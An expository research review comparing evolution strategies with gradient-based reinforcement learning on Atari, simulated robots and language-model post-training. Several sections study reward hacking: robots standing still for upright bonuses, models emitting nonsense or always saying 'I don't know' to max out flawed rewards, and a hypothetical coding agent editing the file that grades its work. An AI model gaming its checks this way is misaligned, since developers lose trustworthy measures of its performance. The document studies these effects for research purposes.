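This is reasonable evidence that evolution can learn from text, but not that it learns better than gradient descent. The two networks had different designs, and developers normally train transformers with stronger methods than plain gradient descent. The largest population also used about 180 times as much processor time as the gradient-trained transformer. A population of two did far worse than the large ones on the same data.

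Post-training with the same method, EGGROLL, was much easier. In 12 hours on 32 processors, it raised a pretrained 14-billion-weight model's score from 13% to 30% on one year's AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the next year's.

The September 2026 follow-up by Kaya and Hashemi improved EGGROLL but did not extend the pretraining experiment. EGGROLL tests every noise direction twice, once forward and once backward. Kaya and Hashemi tested each direction once and compared its score with the average of the other mutants, so they could try more directions in the same time. In 14 post-training comparisons, on models of up to 14 billion weights, their method was significantly better in 11 and significantly worse in none. On GSM8K, an 8-billion-weight model scored 14.1 percentage points higher than with the original method.

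Even if evolution could pretrain a large model, the result would probably resemble a language model more than an evolved robot, because its score would still depend on predicting human text.

### What agents evolved from scratch can tell us about language models

An agent evolved from random weights is good evidence of what selecting for a high score can produce without human examples. If such an agent exploits a flaw in its score, it can't have copied the trick from people. The agent is much weaker evidence of how often a language model would exploit such a flaw, because the behaviours that are easy to reach from random weights differ from those that are easy to reach from a pretrained model.

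Pretraining can make an exploit less likely. The tall robot, which is scored by the furthest point its body reaches, may discover toppling before walking if it starts from random weights. A robot that had first learned to imitate walking people would start with a good score, and small changes to its weights might never produce a fall that scored higher.

Starting from a pretrained model can have the opposite effect on exploits that need knowledge or planning. Suppose a programming agent can get full marks by editing the file that checks its work. A random network would almost never produce the series of sensible commands this takes, but a pretrained model might try it once in 1,000 attempts. If RL samples 800 attempts per step, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them uses the exploit, which RL can then reinforce. ES would likewise favour mutants that tried it more often. The absence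 of such an exploit in agents evolved from scratch is therefore weak evidence that language models won't learn it.

A language model's traits are also harder to trace to their source. If an evolved agent avoids being switched off, selection or drift must have produced that behaviour during its evolution. A language model may do the same because characters in its training text do. Developers can check by testing the model before post-training and at intervals during it. If the behaviour is present from the start and doesn't become more common, it probably came from the text. If it becomes more common in most runs, the post-training score is the more likely cause.

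This contrast may fade as post-training gets longer. Most of the evidence that post-training draws on existing abilities comes from short runs on tasks with short answers. Gan and Isola found that RandOpt's gains levelled off in large models and large populations, and they suggest that further progress may require moving well away from the pretrained weights, where random changes rarely help. The further training moves a model from those weights, the more of its behaviour will come from optimising the score, and the more relevant findings about agents evolved from scratch become.

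## Do equal scores in games and robot control mean equal behaviour?

Evolution strategies (ES) can match the scores of gradient-based RL on many games and simulated robots, but equal scores are weak evidence of similar behaviour. A score reduces a whole episode to one number, and quite different behaviour can produce the same number. Researchers who watched the agents often found that they behaved differently. A habit found in evolved agents may therefore not appear in RL agents trained on the same task, even if their scores match.

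### The record on Atari and simulated robots

Salimans and colleagues trained networks with ES on 51 Atari games and compared their scores with those published for A3C, a gradient-based RL method. ES played a billion frames of each game in about an hour on 720 processors, while A3C had played 320 million over a day. Both used about the same amount of neural-network computation, even though ES played more frames, because ES does no backpropagation and has no value network. ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28.

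Although ES and A3C nearly tied overall, their scores differed widely in some games. ES scored 11,200 to A3C's 106 in Kangaroo, but 9.5 to A3C's 552 in Breakout.

The scores matched more closely on simulated robots. On six tasks, with identical networks for both methods, ES reached the score that TRPO had achieved after 5 million time steps. On every task, ES needed fewer steps than TRPO to make the first quarter of this progress. To reach the full score, it needed less than a third of TRPO's steps on a swimming robot, but seven to eight times as many on a hopping robot and a two-legged walker.

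Later in 2017, Such and colleagues added their genetic algorithm to the comparison, on 13 Atari games. Their table includes DQN, which learns to predict how much reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest prediction.

| | DQN | A3C | ES | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per game | 200 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Training time | 7–10 days | 4 days | 1 hour | 1 hour, or 4 on one desktop |
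| Games with the best score | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 4,536 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −6,502 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,850 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 798 |

DQN needed far fewer frames than the genetic algorithm but about five times as much computation, so either method can look more efficient depending on the measure. The A3C scores came from a different test, in which games began at points taken from human play.

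Some of these games may be easy, since the best of Such and colleagues' random networks beat DQN on three of the 13, ES on three and A3C on six. The genetic algorithm did less well on robot control. It trained a simulated humanoid to walk, but took about 15 times as long as ES and produced a slightly worse result.

Milano and Nolfi reviewed later comparisons in 2022 and found no general advantage for either approach. They point out that comparing the two on equal numbers of time steps favours RL, because each step of RL uses more computation.

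In *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining*, Martínez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) again found that the result depended on the task. In Breakout, ES agents playing from the screen image broke about 1.5 bricks per game, while DQN broke about 30. On the "half-cheetah", a running robot, PPO learned about 20 times as fast as ES. On the hopper and the two-legged walker, PPO's scores stayed low, whereas ES solved the hopper and made some progress with the walker. ES results also varied less from run to run.

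These figures reflect one experimental setup more than the limits of either method. Salimans and colleagues list a Breakout score of 304 for DQN, ten times what Martínez and colleagues obtained, and other groups have trained PPO to control similar hoppers and walkers.

### How much a tie can prove

Suppose two methods trained on the same task would reach equal scores 90% of the time if they behaved similarly, and 60% of the time if they behaved differently. These figures are illustrative, but 60% is plausible because many tasks allow several good strategies, some have a maximum score that any competent agent reaches, and researchers tend to adjust a new method until it is competitive.

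A tie then multiplies the odds of similar behaviour by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Someone who began by putting the probability of similar behaviour at 50% would now put it at 60%, and someone who began at 20% would put it at 27%.

On the same assumptions, a clear difference in scores is more informative than similar scores. It would happen 10% of the time with similar behaviour and 40% of the time with different behaviour, so it divides the odds of similar behaviour by four, which takes even odds down to a probability of 20%. On Atari, ES and A3C were roughly even across 51 games but far apart in many of them. Two methods that played every game in the same way should have had similar scores in every game. The Atari results, which people cite as a tie, are therefore evidence against similar behaviour.

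Five ties would multiply the odds of equal behaviour by about 7.6 if they were independent, but ties on five walking robots are far from independent when they come from one simulator and one team chose the settings. The strength of the evidence also depends on the task. If a maze had only one route to the exit, so that different behaviour produced equal scores just 5% of the time, a single tie would multiply the odds by 18.

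Equal scores at balancing a pole on a cart are weak evidence of equal behaviour, since any adequate controller gets full marks. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, trained the same kind of small network with a genetic algorithm and with a simple gradient-based RL method. Both networks kept the pole up for the maximum 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes.

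Midler and Pan Vazquez then gave each network 10,000 random combinations of cart position, pole angle and their speeds, and recorded how hard it pushed the cart and in which direction. The two sets of pushes were distributed differently. Where the distributions differed most, the share of pushes below a given force was 12.5 percentage points higher for one network than for the other. But in the same situation, the two networks pushed in the same direction far more often than chance would predict, and only slightly less often than networks trained by the same method did.

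Midler and Pan Vazquez bred a third network for how well it learned the task with further training. Without that training, it kept the pole up for only about five steps. Yet its distribution of pushes was closer to that of the genetic algorithm's network (a gap of 4.3 points) than the successful gradient-trained network's was. Similarity on this measure therefore had little to do with the score.

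The networks would also hardly ever face most of the random situations. An episode ends once the pole leans more than 0.2 radians, but the test drew angles evenly from −1 to 1, so in about 80% of cases the pole had already fallen too far. The experiment therefore mainly tests behaviour in new situations, where the two methods agreed in broad direction but not in detail.

### What the agents do in Atari games

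*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) is the broadest comparison of behaviour. It covers agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 games, with at least three runs of each. All the agents used the same basic network, apart from some differences near the output. Two of the algorithms, ES and the genetic algorithm, are evolutionary, and the other five use gradients. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X are value-based, which means they learn to predict the reward that will follow each action. A2C (a close relative of A3C) and IMPALA are policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action.

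In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and has to surface periodically for oxygen. Every run of ES, the genetic algorithm and A2C ended up with the same poor strategy of diving to the bottom and shooting fish until the oxygen ran out. The value-based methods played better, and Ape-X learned to surface and refill. A map of the game's memory states confirmed that ES and A2C spent their time in similar situations, while Ape-X visited others.

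A2C learns by backpropagation, so the use of gradients did not determine which agents surfaced. Such and colleagues suggest that methods that search directly for a better policy, whether by gradients or by mutation, tend to settle on the first strategy that earns reward, and that learning the value of each action can prevent this. Surfacing interrupts the shooting and brings reward only later, which fits their explanation. They did not test it by changing one part of an algorithm at a time.

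Seaquest also shows that agents with similar behaviour can score differently. In the 2017 results, the genetic algorithm scored 798, ES 1,390 and A2C 1,764. If these earlier agents used the same strategy, some must have carried it out much better than others. The 10% chance of unequal scores in the calculation above is therefore probably too low if "similar behaviour" means only the same general strategy.

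The paper on the genetic algorithm reports a similar result in a maze. Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues rewarded a small robot for reducing its straight-line distance to a goal, which led it into dead ends. The genetic algorithm and DQN got stuck in the same trap. A2C often entered that trap early in training but finally got stuck somewhere else. ES also failed, and did worse than the genetic algorithm. Where an agent got stuck did not depend simply on whether it had evolved.

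The paper introducing the Atari collection compares behaviour across more games using an image classifier trained to guess from a single frame which algorithm was playing. The classifier's average F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in several games, including Asterix and Venture. Agents trained by different algorithms therefore reach recognisably different situations.

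This does not show that each algorithm has its own strategy. A better player reaches later screens, so the classifier may have relied partly on differences in skill. Such and colleagues also tested it on a fifth of the frames they had collected, not on frames from newly trained agents, so it may have learned patterns specific to individual networks.

The evolved and gradient-trained networks differed more clearly in their first-layer filters, the small grids of weights that respond to patterns in the image. In the gradient-trained networks, the filters sometimes resembled edge detectors and gave more weight to the current frame than to the three before it. The evolved networks' filters looked less regular and did not give the current frame more weight, even in games where evolution did well. Gradient-trained filters also looked random in games where training had failed. The difference in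 filters did not always affect behaviour, since A2C and the evolved agents played Seaquest in the same way.

### Standing still for points

In other games, agents trained with ES and with a policy-gradient method behave quite differently. Milano and Nolfi trained agents on Centipede and Breakout with ES and PPO and recorded where the player spent its time. In both games, the ES agents moved to one spot and stayed there for most of the game, while the PPO agents moved about. Staying put is an excellent strategy in Centipede, so ES beat PPO there. It works poorly in Breakout, where the player has to keep returning a ball, and ES lost. In 2017, ES had also beaten A3C in Centipede and lost to it in Breakout.

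The difference is even clearer in robot control, where the score can rise while the behaviour gets worse. *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, 2019) trained five simulated robots with ES and PPO, using rewards that other researchers had designed for RL. The robots earned points for moving toward a target and, in most cases, one point for every step they stayed upright, with deductions for wasted effort. ES earned more reward than PPO on four of the five robots. But the PPO robots walked further toward the target, while most of the ES robots had learned to stand still without falling.

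A robot that stands still can outscore one that walks, so choosing by score alone can favour the one that doesn't walk. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a motionless robot can collect about 1,000 points. If a walking robot earns an extra point per step for its speed but falls after 400 steps, it collects only 800.

Pagliuca and colleagues then designed rewards to suit ES. For the hopper and the two-legged walker, they rewarded speed alone, and ES learned to move well. The other robots needed a few extra terms, in one case to stop ES from exploiting a flaw in the simulator. With these rewards, PPO did badly on every robot except the humanoid. On the hopper and the walker it hardly improved, and on two others it improved and then got worse. The humanoid was the only robot whose new reward still included a large bonus for staying upright (0.75 points per step), which fits the finding that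 PPO needs such a bonus to get started.

Milano and Nolfi attribute both sets of results to noise in the actions. Within an episode, ES networks respond to the same situation in almost the same way each time, so they can hold a player on an exact spot or a robot in an exact pose. PPO's random variations, which are largest early in training, keep knocking the player off its spot and the robot off balance. A robot trained with PPO therefore has to learn to balance before it can learn to walk, and a bonus for staying upright rewards balancing.

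Milano and Nolfi say that PPO cannot find the minimal strategies at all. This may be too strong, since they also note that PPO's randomness usually shrinks during training. More likely, the randomness keeps these strategies from earning much reward early on, and PPO has converged on a different strategy by the time the randomness is small.

To test the explanation, they trained three robots with ES under three levels of action noise. Very small noise (a standard deviation of 0.01) significantly improved the results for the hopper and the humanoid and made no significant difference for the walker. Noise as large as PPO's made the results worse for all three. This confirms that heavy action noise makes the task harder for ES, but the test measured only scores, so it leaves open whether noise would stop ES agents from parking in Breakout or standing still for a bonus. Training ES agents on those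 tasks with PPO's noise and watching what they do would settle that.

Results from two other gradient-based RL methods suggest that determinism is only part of the cause. Without the upright bonus, TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, failed on the walker and in some runs on the hopper. SAC usually learned to walk without the bonus, although it learns a random policy and is rewarded for keeping it random. If determinism were the whole explanation, TD3 should have done as well as ES, and SAC should have struggled like PPO. TD3 does add some noise to its actions while it explores, so it is not a perfect control. Milano and Nolfi conclude that the methods also differ in how well they explore, whether or not their policies are random.

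The difference can also disappear when the task changes. On a third robot, which has to cross rough ground with obstacles, all four methods learned to walk without the bonus and covered less distance with it.

Luck also affects the methods differently. In a volleyball game with random serves, PPO learned quickly and ES failed. PPO can allow for a difficult serve in its value estimates, whereas ES uses only the final score. When Milano and Nolfi followed each random serve with its mirror image, so that both players faced equally difficult serves, ES learned to play. ES could therefore learn the skill, but luck in the serves had made it hard to tell which mutants were better.

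### Learning in stages

Tasks that build on each other have produced some of the largest gaps between evolution and reinforcement learning. In *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) studied transfer learning, in which an agent uses what it learned on an easier task to master a harder one. In one test, a simple robot had to pass seven markers in a maze in the right order.

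They tested PPO, NEAT, HyperNEAT, CMA-ES and MAP-Elites, running each method ten times. CMA-ES is a form of ES that learns which combinations of weight changes tend to help, and MAP-Elites keeps the best agent found for each type of behaviour.

| Method | How far the robot got |
|---|---|
| NEAT | About five of seven stepping stones |
| HyperNEAT and CMA-ES | About three |
| PPO, with or without being told the next goal | The first |
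| MAP-Elites | Low reward, but it explored the whole maze |

PPO and MAP-Elites had similarly low scores for different reasons. The PPO robot stayed near the first stone. MAP-Elites produced robots that reached every part of the maze, including the end, but did not pass the stones in order. A developer who wanted a robot that could navigate the maze would prefer MAP-Elites, but could not tell this from the scores.

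PPO struggled with the stages rather than the tasks themselves. In another test, a network had to report whether the number of ones in a string of bits was odd or even. The string started at two bits and grew by one each time the network succeeded. PPO got no further than the first level. When Nisioti and colleagues gave it the six-bit version from the start, it solved the task perfectly, while NEAT did slightly worse without the easier levels. They attribute PPO's trouble to the change of task during training, which is a known problem for RL. They add that RL methods designed for such changes might do better.

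NEAT lost its advantage in the maze when a four-legged "ant" replaced the simple robot. With the ant, NEAT also stopped at the first stone. It could not handle the combination of a harder body and a staged task, so the first result is not evidence that evolved agents in general are better at building on earlier skills.

When a robot had to run past obstacles of increasing height, NEAT again scored best. The PPO robot ran fast and often flipped over. But when every obstacle was as high as the hardest ones, the PPO robot got stuck at the first, and the NEAT robot got past them mainly by flipping over. So both methods produced the same undesirable behaviour, at different levels of difficulty.

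### Do the two families differ more than their members?

The published Atari scores allow a rough check. Salimans and colleagues list results for three gradient-based methods and two evolutionary ones. These four games show the range of patterns:

| Game | DQN | A3C | A2C | HyperNEAT | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 304 | 552 | 369 | 3 | 10 |
| Centipede | 3,773 | 3,307 | 2,773 | 25,275 | 7,784 |
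| Frostbite | 157 | 180 | 267 | 2,260 | 370 |
| Robotank | 59 | 2 | 2 | 44 | 12 |

In Breakout, both evolutionary methods (HyperNEAT and ES) scored far below all three gradient-based ones (DQN, A3C and A2C). In Centipede and Frostbite, both evolutionary methods scored above all three, but ES was closer to the best gradient-based method than to HyperNEAT. In Robotank, DQN's score was closer to HyperNEAT's than to A3C's or A2C's.

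Thirty-eight games have no missing or negative scores. In 14 of them, the two evolutionary methods took either the top two places or the bottom two. If being evolutionary had no effect on a method's rank, we would expect this in a fifth of the games, or about eight. So whether a method is evolutionary makes some difference to how well it plays, but in the other 24 games the evolutionary methods did not rank together at the top or bottom. This comparison is limited because the scores come from different teams and test conditions and measure success rather than behaviour.

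Two versions of the same method can also score differently, even when they estimate nearly the same gradient. Sarkar and colleagues compared standard ES with their version, which needs less computation, on 16 tasks learned from scratch. Their version scored higher on seven tasks, the same on seven and lower on two.

Agents' behaviour in Atari games supports the same conclusion. Among the seven algorithms in the 2018 collection, the frame classifier most often confused A2C, ES and the genetic algorithm with one another in Seaquest, and Such and colleagues found a similar pattern across the 13 games they analysed. A2C was therefore harder to tell from the evolved agents than from the value-based agents, even though A2C and the value-based agents are both trained with backpropagation.

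Evolved agents also did not stand out from the rest in tests with noise. When Such and colleagues added noise to the screen image, agents that represent a policy directly, both evolved and gradient-trained, lost a smaller share of their score than value-based agents, perhaps partly because the value-based agents started with higher scores. When they added noise to the weights of the image filters, agents trained with the two policy-gradient methods, A2C and IMPALA, held up better than the evolved agents, though the trend was not decisive. They had expected the evolved agents to hold up best, since those had trained with altered weights.

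On present evidence, evolved and gradient-trained agents differ, but the differences are not generally larger than those within each group. The irregular filters are the best candidate for a trait that separates the two groups. Standing still for a bonus distinguishes ES from PPO, TD3 and SAC, but nobody has shown that a genetic algorithm or NEAT would do the same with those rewards.

Knowing the details of an agent's training is more useful than knowing whether it evolved. Random actions, value estimates, the exact reward and the order of the tasks each explain some of the differences above, and engineers can change most of them whether they use evolution or gradient training. A finding about an ES agent that acts without noise may hold for an RL agent with a nearly deterministic policy but fail for an ES agent with noisy actions.

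No study has yet measured how much the behaviour of agents with equal scores differs between two runs of one algorithm, between two algorithms from the same family, and between two algorithms from different families. The Atari collection would allow this comparison because it includes agents saved when they first reached human-level scores.

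## Do evolved and gradient-tuned language models behave alike?

Language models allow a closer comparison than games or robots, because ES and gradient-based RL can start from the same pretrained network, train on the same questions and use the same score. In most such tests, the two methods reach accuracies within a few percentage points of each other. The models differ more in how varied their answers are and in how training affects skills it did not cover. They may also differ in how readily they exploit a badly designed score.

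### Which method scores higher?

Qiu and colleagues made their case for ES mainly with Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They ran ES on 200 puzzles for 500 steps, with 30 mutants per step, then tested each model on 2,000 new puzzles.

ES used the same settings for all seven models (σ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.0005), and the RL methods scored the same total number of answers as ES. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each of five models solved. It includes two software versions of GRPO, as well as Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops part of the standardisation.

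| Model | Original | PPO | GRPO (GRPO-Zero) | GRPO (VERL) | Dr. GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

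ES scored highest on every model. But on the two smallest Qwen models, changing the GRPO software and its settings mattered more than switching from RL to ES. On the model with 1.5 billion weights, switching from GRPO-Zero to VERL added 13 points, while ES beat the best RL variant by 6.3 points.

Abdi and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They used the ES program of Qiu and colleagues, the VERL version of GRPO and 200 training examples per task. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons.

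| Task | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion: ES | GRPO | Llama 3.2, 1 billion: ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K (school-level problems) | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

Both teams trained these two models on Countdown, so we can see where their results differ. On the Llama model, ES reached 16.8% in the first study and 15.2% in the second, while the best GRPO result was 14.9% in the first and 37.6% in the second. On the Qwen model, both methods did much better in the second study, and GRPO improved more than ES.

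Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO software, the settings or the evaluation may explain the discrepancy. They report each run's peak accuracy, whereas Qiu and colleagues tested ES after a fixed number of steps. Reporting peak accuracy raises the scores of both methods, so it can't easily explain why only GRPO improved on the Llama model. The settings are a more likely cause, since Qiu and colleagues found that RL made little progress unless they chose its learning rate and KL penalty precisely.

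ES and RL perform more similarly on mathematics. Qiu and colleagues used ES to train a 7-billion-weight mathematics model, giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. On five benchmarks, it was about as accurate as three published models trained with RL. The comparison slightly favours ES, because Qiu and colleagues chose their ES models partly by their accuracy on the same benchmarks. One of the RL models had also trained on different data. Together with the near-ties that Hoy and colleagues found, these results suggest that well-tuned ES and RL reach similar accuracy, and that a large gap often means one of them was badly tuned.

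### A reward for short answers

A flawed reward is a better test of whether two models behave alike than accuracy on a problem both can learn to solve, because there is more than one way to score well. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give short answers, using a reward that depended only on length. The reward was higher the closer an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, whether or not the answer was right. For "3 + 5", any single character would receive the maximum reward.

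Qiu and colleagues trained on only two questions, the sum and a logic question about whether penguins can fly, and tested on eight others, such as the capital of France. They ran each setting four times for 1,000 steps. They scaled the reward so that an answer of exactly the target length scores 1 and an answer 2,000 characters off scores 0.

| Method | KL penalty | Reward | KL divergence from the original model | Nonsense answers |
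|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

With little or no KL penalty for moving away from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced a model that answered with short strings of meaningless symbols. ES never did, although it had no such penalty. Its rewards were also much more consistent from run to run.

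The table leaves out the GRPO models that hacked the reward by producing nonsense. ES matched the remaining GRPO models, but the table doesn't show whether it scored as highly as the excluded ones. The averages are also unreliable. A stronger KL penalty should keep a model closer to the original, yet both GRPO settings with the stronger penalties ended up further away than the setting with no penalty.

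Eight ES runs without a hack are also too few to show that ES is safe. If ES hacked this reward in 31% of runs, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no hacks in eight runs. The low KL divergence doesn't hold for every task either. Hoy and colleagues found that ES moved a model's outputs less than GRPO did when training on Countdown (0.21 against 0.38), but slightly more on chemistry (1.42 against 1.31).

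### Why might ES avoid a hack?

One of the two explanations Qiu and colleagues offer is smoothing, in which ES favours weights whose mutants also score well. Suppose a network hacks the reward by producing nonsense and scores 1.0, but only a fifth of its mutants keep the hack and the rest score 0.3. The mutants average 0.44, so ES would favour a network that gives honest short answers and whose mutants average 0.88. If 95% of the mutants kept the hack, however, they would average 0.965 and ES would favour the hack. The explanation therefore depends on how fragile the hack is, which nobody measured in this experiment. Qiu and colleagues say they still lack direct evidence that smoothing explains the difference between the methods.

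In the Sudoku runs by Dailey and colleagues, a model kept improving although its mutants scored worse. This also casts some doubt on the idea that evolution cannot reach a hack whose mutants do poorly.

Their other explanation is that GRPO is more likely to find a hack in the first place. GRPO draws each token at random, so it occasionally produces very unlikely answers. It samples 30 answers to each of two questions at each step, or 60,000 answers over 1,000 steps. A nonsense answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would turn up about six times, and GRPO would reward it each time. The ES mutants always output their most probable token, so they produce nonsense only if a mutation makes it the most probable option.

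An experimenter could separate the two explanations by taking a model that GRPO has trained to produce nonsense and continuing its training with ES. The model should move back toward words if averaging works against the hack, but keep producing nonsense if ES had only failed to find the hack. Repeating the original experiment with smaller mutations would be harder to interpret. Dailey and colleagues found that smaller mutations made ES learn Sudoku less well, so ES might miss the hack only because it was a weaker optimiser.

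### A reward that ES did hack

ES does hack some rewards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) used ES to train models to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The training program asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. In one version of the experiment, the model earned a point if it answered correctly and said it knew, or answered incorrectly and said it didn't.

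A model can get full marks under this rule by getting every question wrong and always saying it doesn't know the answer. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned this strategy when trained with ES. It answered every trivia question with "I don't know", and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. After Park and colleagues adjusted the step size, the collapse stopped, but accuracy still fell from 42.9% to 35.7%. Adding a point for each correct answer removed the incentive, and accuracy was 41.9%.

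This result fits the averaging explanation. A model can answer "I don't know" to any question, so many different weight settings probably produce that answer, and most mutants would keep it. Averaging would not protect against this kind of hack. Park and colleagues tested the flawed reward only with ES, so it is unclear how often GRPO would have hacked it in comparison.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise attributes hacking to capable models optimising a stand-in for the real goal, rather than to particular training choices. If so, replacing GRPO with ES may change which hacks a model finds, but developers would still have to correct the reward.

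Qiu and colleagues also suggest that models tuned with evolution strategies (ES) are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. Their experiments covered puzzles, mathematics and answer length, so they give little support to this claim. Models also learn guardrails before this tuning, and the score used in tuning doesn't measure them. Researchers disagree about whether ES preserves such earlier skills.

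### One attempt or many

Accuracy on a single attempt is a poor measure of how varied a model's answers are, so researchers also use Pass@K, the percentage of problems for which at least one of K sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while another has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first model's Pass@1 and Pass@32 are both 50%. The second model's Pass@1 is 10%, but its Pass@32 is 97%.

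RL often raises Pass@1 by making a model repeat its most successful answers. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In entropy collapse, this spread falls sharply during training, and the model then gives nearly the same answer every time.

Training on correct answers can make some correct answers rarer. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 70% of the time, solves it by a rare method 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. Both methods earn the same reward. In the simplest form of policy gradient, the push on each option is its probability times its advantage, and the advantage of a correct answer is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The common method gets a push of 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 and the rare one a push of 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, the common method's larger push makes the rare method less likely, even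 though the rare method is always right.

Ba and colleagues compared ES and GRPO using equal amounts of computation. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks, including programming and science questions. They trained a fourth on harder mathematics and tested it on four competition-style benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved.

| Model | One attempt: original | GRPO | ES | 32 attempts: original | GRPO | ES |
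|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO did best on a single attempt with every model, and ES did best over 16 and 32 attempts. After training on GSM8K, GRPO fell below the original model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. In the run where Ba and colleagues tracked entropy, it dropped substantially under GRPO and changed little under ES.

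Many of these differences are small. On the 7-billion-weight model, ES lowered single-attempt accuracy slightly and hardly changed Pass@32, so it has an advantage there only because GRPO made the model worse. In the fourth row, ES leads GRPO by 0.9 points over 32 attempts, but three of the four benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems. ES solved one more problem than GRPO on two of these and one fewer on the third.

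*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, ES typically matched RL at two attempts and did better with more. The paper also counted the problems that a 7-billion-weight mathematics model became able or unable to solve after training, using a published model for the RL results.

| Benchmark | Gained: ES | Gained: RL | Lost: ES | Lost: RL |
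|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

In total, ES gained 84 problems and lost 24, while RL gained 52 and lost 106, so the ES model did more than keep the original model's abilities. On more than a quarter of the problems that RL had lost, the RL model gave almost the same wrong answer every time. The ES model's wrong answers were more scattered, so a correct answer can more easily be the most common one. When Hayes and colleagues took the most common of many answers, ES overtook RL on all three benchmarks.

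### Where the variety comes from

Ba and colleagues trace the advantage of ES to differences among its mutants. Suppose one mutant solves a problem 20% of the time and another 60%. One answer from each gives a 68% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8 × 0.4). Two answers from a single model with the same average success rate, 40%, give a 64% chance. But developers discard the mutants and keep one model, so the benefit survives only if the update passes it on to that model. Ba and colleagues prove that this can happen under certain conditions, but they do not show that those conditions hold in every real run.

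The way ES scores its mutants may be a simpler explanation. In the version by Qiu and colleagues, each mutant gives only its most probable answer. Once that answer is correct, raising its probability from 60% to 99% does little to improve the ES score, whereas GRPO continues to raise it. If this is the cause, scoring randomly sampled answers should make ES lose some of its variety. The difference would then come from a choice engineers can change, like the action noise that separated ES from PPO in robot control.

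The comparison also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Hayes and colleagues used 0.6 for all models. A higher setting might restore some of the variety that RL removed, so the comparison may overstate how much variety is permanently lost.

ES can narrow a model's behaviour too. After Qiu and colleagues used it to train a model on small Sudoku puzzles, the model consistently worked through them in one way, whereas the original had used several. Variety also has a drawback that Pass@K doesn't measure, because it counts only successes. A method that keeps rare correct answers will probably keep rare harmful ones as well. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, a tester who asks once will usually miss it, and one who asks 20 times will see it only 64% of the time.

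### Does ES make models forget?

Abdi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and tested it during training on HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Under ES, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best level. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The researchers attribute the drop to the size of the weight changes, which were about a thousand times as large under ES as under GRPO after 500 steps.

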